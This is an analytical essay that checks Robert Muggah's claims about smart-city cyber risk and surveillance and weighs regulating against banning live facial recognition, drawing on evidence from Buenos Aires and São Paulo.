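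Reports of AI-assisted attacks have since strengthened his warning. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, as Newsweek reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The attacks on Suisun City and Lancaster are not examples of the rise that the British centre reported, because they came before it.

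A resident of a small American town with old computers may well have more to fear this year from ransomware than from cameras. But everyone in city hall wants ransomware to stop, and the towns usually get their systems back. Surveillance, by contrast, is funded, and the police want it to continue. Where courts and newspapers are weak, residents may never learn how officials use it. Muggah's ranking is reasonable for some cities, but he and Walton present it as true of smart cities in general, which the evidence does not support.

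### Countries, cameras and devices

Muggah and Walton write that cities in at least 56 countries use AI surveillance. That number matches a Carnegie Endowment index (2019), but there it counts countries with smart-city or "safe city" platforms (the latter are networks of cameras and sensors for public security). The index lists AI surveillance of some kind in 75 of 176 countries, including facial recognition in 64, so the essay understated the spread. By 2022 the total had reached 97 of 179 countries, with smart-city platforms in 64 and facial recognition in 78, according to the *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022).

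These totals show only where researchers found the technology, not how much governments use it or whether they use it lawfully. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* adds that the 2019 index mixed ordinary video cameras with AI systems, which made China and Western democracies look more alike than they are.

The essay is also right that China exports much of this technology. Feldstein reports that more than 80 countries use it and that two Chinese firms, Hikvision and Dahua, make nearly 40 per cent of the world's surveillance cameras. But American, European and Japanese firms also sell to authoritarian governments, and 52 of the 97 countries in the 2022 index were democracies. The equipment does not always achieve much. Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat for several years afterward. The Carnegie Endowment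 concluded that the quality of a country's government is the most important factor in whether it uses the technology for repression. This fits Muggah's view that whether a sensor does good or harm depends on the people who run it.

The essay's claim that 18 of the world's 20 most surveilled cities are in China is harder to check. Two months later, ASIS International's *The Rise of the Surveillance State* gave the number as 16, from an annual ranking by the consumer technology site Comparitech. Comparitech's latest update no longer counts cameras in individual Chinese cities. It divides a reported 700 million cameras by the national population and gives every Chinese city the same result, 494 per 1,000 people, so it can't show which cities belong in the top 20.

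China almost certainly still leads. Even the 2021 figure for the Chinese city of Taiyuan, 117 cameras per 1,000 people, is well above the 79 in Hyderabad, India, the highest count Comparitech now gives outside China. But rankings depend on which cameras researchers count. Lahore ranks high on the current list largely because its count includes 400,000 private cameras that the authorities have mapped. PetaPixel's *These Cities Have the Most Surveillance Cameras in The World* (2025) reports that a different study, which covered cameras that governments control or can access, put Washington, D.C., first.

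Muggah and Walton's forecast that there could be over 75 billion connected devices by 2025 was much too high. The number seems to come from IHS's *Tech Companies Creating Strategic Platforms to Support the Internet of Things* (2016), which predicted 75.4 billion, so it was five years old when they used it. The actual number at the end of 2025 was about 21 billion, according to IoT Analytics (2026) and Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026). IHS may have included computers and smartphones, but the world's roughly eight billion people don't have enough of them to explain a gap of 54 billion.

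In 2020 Muggah expected cities soon to be managing "hundreds of billions" of devices that nobody could patch or upgrade. Better forecasts were available. The research firm Machina had predicted 27 billion devices in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *The number of IoT devices to grow to 27 billion in 2025*. Almost 60 per cent of today's devices are consumer goods, such as televisions and smart speakers, which no city manages. Muggah's figure makes the danger from devices seem closer and larger than it was, but his basic argument does not depend on it, since one neglected server can be enough to close a city hall.

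### What he would have cities do

Muggah and Walton want governments to require a minimum of password protection, authentication (a check on who is connecting) and encryption in every connected device sold or used in their territory. A city can easily write this into its own purchasing contracts, but it has much less control over the refrigerators and watches that residents buy, so the requirement would depend mostly on national rules. New rules also do little to secure devices already on the street, especially if, as Muggah says, nobody can patch them.

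In the 2020 article, Muggah recommends more steps that a city can take by itself. It should split its networks so that a breach at one point does not bring down everything, and have a plan and staff ready before an attack. He also recommends regular training, hiring hackers to test the city's defences, and buying insurance. He says that human error often causes the worst problems, and that routine measures such as software updates, frequent backups and a second login step can be decisive. The British centre's finding about good practice suggests that such measures still matter against attackers who use AI.

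Fort Scott, Kansas, shows the value of separate networks. Ransomware forced the city to shut down City Hall and its core network in 2026, but its public safety and industrial control systems remained isolated (Topping, 2026, *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack*). This is a single case, and Fort Scott may have been lucky in other ways, but the outcome is what we would expect if Muggah's advice is sound.

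He also wants residents to learn basic digital precautions. These will help them protect their own phones and accounts, but won't help a driver whose plate a police camera has recorded.

His most questionable remedy is in the 2021 essay, where he and Walton want cities to map vulnerable wireless devices in real time and routinely use "passive monitoring across broad-spectrum wireless networks" to find data leaks. Passive monitoring means listening to radio signals without connecting to the devices that send them. This can find a badly configured water meter, but to discover that a device is leaking data, the city has to receive some of that data. The same antenna will also pick up signals from passing phones, watches and perhaps medical devices. Even where encryption hides the content, a device that keeps sending the same identifier can reveal its owner's movements to a chain of receivers.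 A measure meant to protect residents from surveillance could therefore give the city another way to track them.

The authors recognise part of the problem, since they ask cities to explain the monitoring properly to citizens. But explaining the monitoring does not limit it, and they do not say which signals a city must ignore, how long it may keep the others, or whether the police may have access to them.

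The proposal is also close to their firm's business. Muggah's biography in the 2020 article says that at SecDev he helps city leaders through "high resolution data-driven diagnostics". It does not mention wireless monitoring, and people who work on digital risk may recommend more monitoring because they see the failures. Still, a mayor should get a second opinion from someone with nothing to sell. A city could start by checking only the devices it owns and immediately deleting signals from any others.

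## Should Latin American cities regulate facial recognition or ban it?

Muggah would let police use facial recognition, but only under conditions that neither Buenos Aires nor São Paulo has met. Many digital-rights groups in the region want a ban, while mayors and police cite thousands of arrests. The dispute is mainly about live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist.

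### From a face to a police stop

A camera films people as they pass, and software finds each face. The software converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for any two pictures of the same person. It then compares the template with those of everyone on a watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes the match threshold, the system sends an alert.

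São Paulo's system flags a match when the similarity score between two faces reaches 92 per cent, which is not the same as a 92 per cent chance that the match is right. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more of the people police are looking for. An operator compares the two pictures by eye before municipal guards stop the person. If the warrant looks active or the guards can't settle who the person is, they take the person to a police station, where officers can check fingerprints.

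Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and ten of them are on the watchlist. The software recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. That makes nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Roughly 11 out of 12 alerts are therefore wrong, even though the software classifies 99.9 per cent of passengers correctly.

False alarms also increase with the length of the watchlist, because the software compares each passer-by with every face on it. São Paulo's list grew from 80,000 faces to 172,000 in 2025. If the shorter list produced those 100 false alarms, the longer one would produce about 215, assuming that every comparison carries the same small risk. A longer list also catches more wanted people, so the share of correct alerts need not fall, even as the system flags more innocent passengers.

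### What Muggah accepts

*Brazil's Risky Bet on Tech to Fight Crime*, which Muggah and Pedro Augusto Pereira, a senior researcher at Igarapé, published in Americas Quarterly in early 2020, sets conditions for the technology rather than opposing it. Many of these conditions resemble those Igarapé had already set for CrimeRadar, such as tests for bias, plain explanations and a way for people to challenge a mistake. Muggah and Pereira also ask for a public debate and for independent specialists to measure the results. They call data safeguards and evaluation "not optional extras".

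They mention San Francisco, which in 2019 banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition. They predict that a technology has very little chance of success if a democratic community rejects it, but they don't say that a government must accept the rejection. They also don't say what should happen to a system that is already running without the safeguards, which is the usual situation in the region.

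Muggah and Pereira give little evidence about results. They link facial recognition pilots by at least five Brazilian state police forces in 2019 to at least 151 arrests. The number matches a count by the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a Brazilian research network, which found that 90.5 per cent of the 42 people whose race it could establish were black. Muggah and Pereira leave out this finding, although it bears directly on their warning about a country where 64 per cent of prisoners are black. Neither figure shows how many people police stopped by mistake, or whether crime fell.

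Muggah and Pereira write that facial recognition has error rates of 34.7 per cent for black women and 0.8 per cent for white men, and credit the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini. These figures, the best known in the essay, come from *Gender Shades*, her 2018 study with Timnit Gebru, which tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. The study did not test whether software can find a particular person on a watchlist, so its error rates don't show how often black women would trigger false alerts.

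The concern about race is still justified. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software that checks whether two pictures show the same person. Many of the algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for black and Asian faces as for white ones, though the gap varied a lot and was small for some of the most accurate algorithms. Laboratory results are also a poor guide to how well software matches people filmed on a street at night against old mugshots, so a city has to measure errors with its own cameras and watchlist.

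### The case for the cameras and the case for a ban

São Paulo's city government defends its use of facial recognition by citing results. Its programme, Smart Sampa, has returned 3,629 fugitives to prison and helped police make 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act, according to the Prefeitura de São Paulo's October 2026 announcement, *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão*. The next month, the Prefeitura's *Smart Sampa ajuda GCM a localizar 300 pessoas desaparecidas na capital* reported that the programme had helped find 300 missing people. The thousandth fugitive caught was a 70-year-old man sentenced to 32 years for raping a vulnerable person. He had been on the run since 2019 when the cameras identified him entering a public clinic. ABCD Jornal, which reported the arrest in April 2025, also cited a poll in which 89 per cent of residents approved of the programme.

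These benefits are real, but not all of them depend on recognising faces. An operator can see a robbery on an ordinary video feed, so a ban on live facial recognition would not affect most of the 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act. A city could lose the system's help in finding fugitives and missing people. Some of the missing did not want to be found. Of the 63 people the system located over six months in 2025, only 23 went back to their families. Guards took the other 40 to a police station to close the case, a procedure the city describes for adults who are well and don't wish to go home.

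Supporters of a ban, such as the Brazilian campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("get my face out of your sights"), argue that better software would not solve the problem. A live system searches everyone who walks past, whether or not they are suspected of anything, and people can't go about their day without showing their faces. Being searched this way can discourage people from protesting. The watchlist comes from police and court records, so it carries over any discrimination in those records, and a more accurate system would apply that list more efficiently.

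The strongest reply is that an alert tied to a court warrant is arguably less arbitrary than an officer's hunch. Miguel (2026), in *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros*, a critical newspaper column, cites a study by a Brazilian legal defence institute that found black people were up to four times as likely as white people to be stopped by police. But alerts help only if they replace some of the stops based on hunches, and São Paulo has published nothing to suggest that they do.

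In *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Caeiro (2022) finds the arguments for a ban compelling. But she considers stronger safeguards more likely to happen, and better than continued use with weak ones. Her regulation would be stricter than Muggah's because it includes "no-go" zones, such as the indiscriminate use of live facial recognition. That would probably prohibit a network that checks every passer-by across a whole city.

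### Buenos Aires

Buenos Aires introduced live facial recognition in 2019, starting with its rail network. The deputy mayor said it would make the police more efficient. Argentina's transport minister, who said 82 per cent of passengers already felt safe on trains, expected the cameras to make them feel safer. Caeiro concludes that governments in the region seem to adopt the technology largely to show voters that they are acting on crime.

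That July, police stopped Guillermo Ibarrola at a station and held him for six days over a robbery in Bahía Blanca, hundreds of kilometres away. The software had recognised him correctly, but someone had entered his identity number in the file of another man with the same name. The bias tests that Muggah and Pereira recommend would not have caught that error.

A digital-rights group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, sued the city. In April 2022 a judge suspended the system after evidence emerged that the city had requested biometric data on millions of people from the national identity registry, although the list of fugitives had only about 40,000 names. In September another judge ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally. The city had not assessed the effect on people's rights, and the oversight commission that city law required did not exist. An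 appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023 but let the city bring the system back once proper controls were working.

Supporters of regulation can point out that the courts did enforce the rules. But the courts took three years, and they acted only because a small group of lawyers sued. The city had promised oversight in law but ran the cameras without it, which is what supporters of a ban expect to happen.

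### São Paulo

In 2018 the private operator of Line 4 of the São Paulo metro fitted platform doors with cameras that guessed the age, gender and mood of passengers looking at advertisements. A consumer group sued, and in 2021 a court ordered the company to pay 100,000 reais in damages. The system did not identify anyone, so the case set no rule for police watchlists.

Smart Sampa began in July 2024 and is far larger. By September 2025 it had 40,000 cameras, half of them belonging to businesses, apartment blocks and private homes, and the city now puts the total at 50,000. An electronic counter outside the control room, called the "Prisômetro" or prisonometer, displays the number of arrests, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2026). A critic told Brasil de Fato that the counter was political marketing, while the city called it transparency.

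The city does publish more than most. The Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*, its second transparency report, gives these results for facial recognition alerts between 22 May and 22 November 2025:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Arrested on an active warrant | 1,198 |
| Taken to a police station and released: warrant out of date | 88 |
| Taken to a police station and released: face did not match | 36 |
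| Taken to a police station and released: faulty record | 5 |
| Released on the spot | 7 |
| All stops | 1,334 |

About one stop in ten therefore ended without an arrest, and in about one in 37, police took someone to the station because of a misidentification. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition in Sao Paulo Leads to Mistaken Arrests* (2026) attributes the release of more than 8 per cent of those detained to identification errors, but by the city's count, most releases were due to old warrants. The city also says that it arrested nobody because of a facial recognition error, which is true only if being forced to go to a police station doesn't count as an arrest.

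The 36 mismatches are the errors that a human operator failed to catch. The city does not report how many alerts its operators rejected or how many faces the cameras scanned, so outsiders can't calculate how often the software is wrong. Miguel reports 211 wrongful trips to the station in the year to November 2025, 28 per cent of them because of the face match. That is about 59 people, which implies roughly 23 in the first six months and 36 in the second. The number probably rose because the city had added cameras and more than doubled the watchlist, even though it had also raised the match threshold from 90 to 92 per cent.

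The report is weakest on race. The warrants gave no race for 592 of the 1,198 people arrested. Of the other 606, 58 per cent were black or brown and 41 per cent white. Race is also missing for 27 of the 36 people whose faces did not match. The city takes this information from the warrant, so the remaining nine entries may describe the wanted person instead of the innocent one. Nobody can use these figures to test whether the system misidentifies black residents more often.

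Outdated warrants do more damage than incorrect facial matches. Miguel recounts one case in which guards at a public clinic arrested a man on a 2018 warrant, although he was already serving his sentence under an open regime. A judge noticed the mistake the next day, but the city had already put the arrest on YouTube, where the man's colleagues saw it while he was applying for a job as a driver. The state's lawyers blamed the national warrant database. A court awarded him 5,000 reais, a little under 1,000 dollars. He got the kind of recourse Muggah asks for, but only after a lawsuit, and the sum is too small to make the authorities more careful.

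A shorter watchlist would prevent many of these errors. Half of the 88 out-of-date warrants were for unpaid child support. If São Paulo had searched only for people wanted for murder, robbery or rape, it would still have made about 200 of the arrests, and it would have detained 23 people on out-of-date warrants instead of 88. The true number of arrests for serious crimes is probably somewhat higher, because the city records half of all arrests under a mixed category or lists no offence for them.

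Crobelatti (2026), in *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa*, reports that 181 logins and passwords for the system were later exposed in a public online repository for about 11 months. Outsiders could use them to watch more than 58,000 cameras, including some in nurseries, schools and hospitals, look up people and number plates, and add data to the system. Journalists, not the city, found the leak. Because users shared predictable passwords, the access records can't show who was watching. Bolina (2026), in *Vazamentos do Smart Sampa expõem riscos da vigilância em SP*, counts two leaks in all.

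The national human rights council has asked state prosecutors to have the system suspended. Muggah's own conditions also support a suspension, because São Paulo has no usable figures on race, no published independent evaluation, and a serious failure of data protection. A suspension would have a drawback, since the system was leading to about 200 arrests a month, including those of some murderers and rapists. But police can still look for these people in other ways, and the city could restart with a short list of serious offences once outsiders had tested the system. A permanent ban makes more sense if a city has had a chance to fix its system and still doesn't meet the conditions, or if residents don't want to live under such cameras.

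### What Brazilian law allows

Brazil has no national law that settles the matter. Its general data protection law, which São Paulo says it follows in full, largely exempts public security and leaves it to a separate law. On 10 December 2024, the Senate passed a broad AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023), where a special committee held 12 hearings between May and September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). It does not appear to have become law since.

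Even if the Senate's text becomes law, it may change little in São Paulo. It prohibits live biometric identification in public spaces but makes exceptions for finding missing people, recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants, which are Smart Sampa's main uses of facial recognition.

A narrower bill, which would limit facial recognition and require human intervention, was on the Chamber's agenda for the week of 14 July 2026, according to Gazeta Digital's *Câmara dos deputados pode votar projeto sobre câmeras de reconhecimento facial*. It is unclear whether the deputies voted on it. São Paulo already has an operator check every alert, so requiring human intervention would not alone have prevented the 36 mismatches. In October the human rights council based its complaint on its own 2025 resolution on facial recognition, which requires secure access, records that identify each user,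 and supervision.

### Rules made in the region

By 2023 Muggah had become more cautious. In *AI and the Global South*, an essay for Project Syndicate, he and his co-authors write that where the effects of powerful algorithms are disputed or unknown, "the precautionary principle would ...". They also cite, with apparent approval, the UN human rights chief's call for moratoriums. The 2020 essay called for safeguards alongside the technology, whereas this one suggests putting them first.

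The paper also criticizes the debate on AI rules for taking place mostly in North America and Western Europe. Poorer countries have their own needs and inequalities, and imported tools could do more harm than good if they are adopted before there are institutions to govern them. To help fill this gap, Igarapé and the American think tank New America set up the Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics for Security and Development, a group of 15 technologists, researchers and activists from the Americas, Africa and Asia.

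The Igarapé Institute's *Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics for Security and Sustainable Development* (2024) says the task force planned short briefs after each meeting and a public report in early 2024. The main result was *Responsible and Safe AI* (Neaher, Laforge and colleagues, 2024), a guide for policymakers published that April and co-written by Muggah. The task force wants AI systems to be fair, participatory, representative, interpretable and accountable, principles that European or US policymakers could also have proposed. Two of its other recommendations fit Latin America better: governments should have ways to learn as much about a product as its seller knows, and developers should collect local data instead of relying on data from rich countries.

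Three months before São Paulo launched Smart Sampa, Neaher and colleagues warned that arrests based on AI outputs can endanger innocent people, and they asked for safeguards and for monitoring once a system is in use. Their table of possible policies includes limiting facial recognition, but they do not say which limits a city should choose or when it should refuse the technology altogether.
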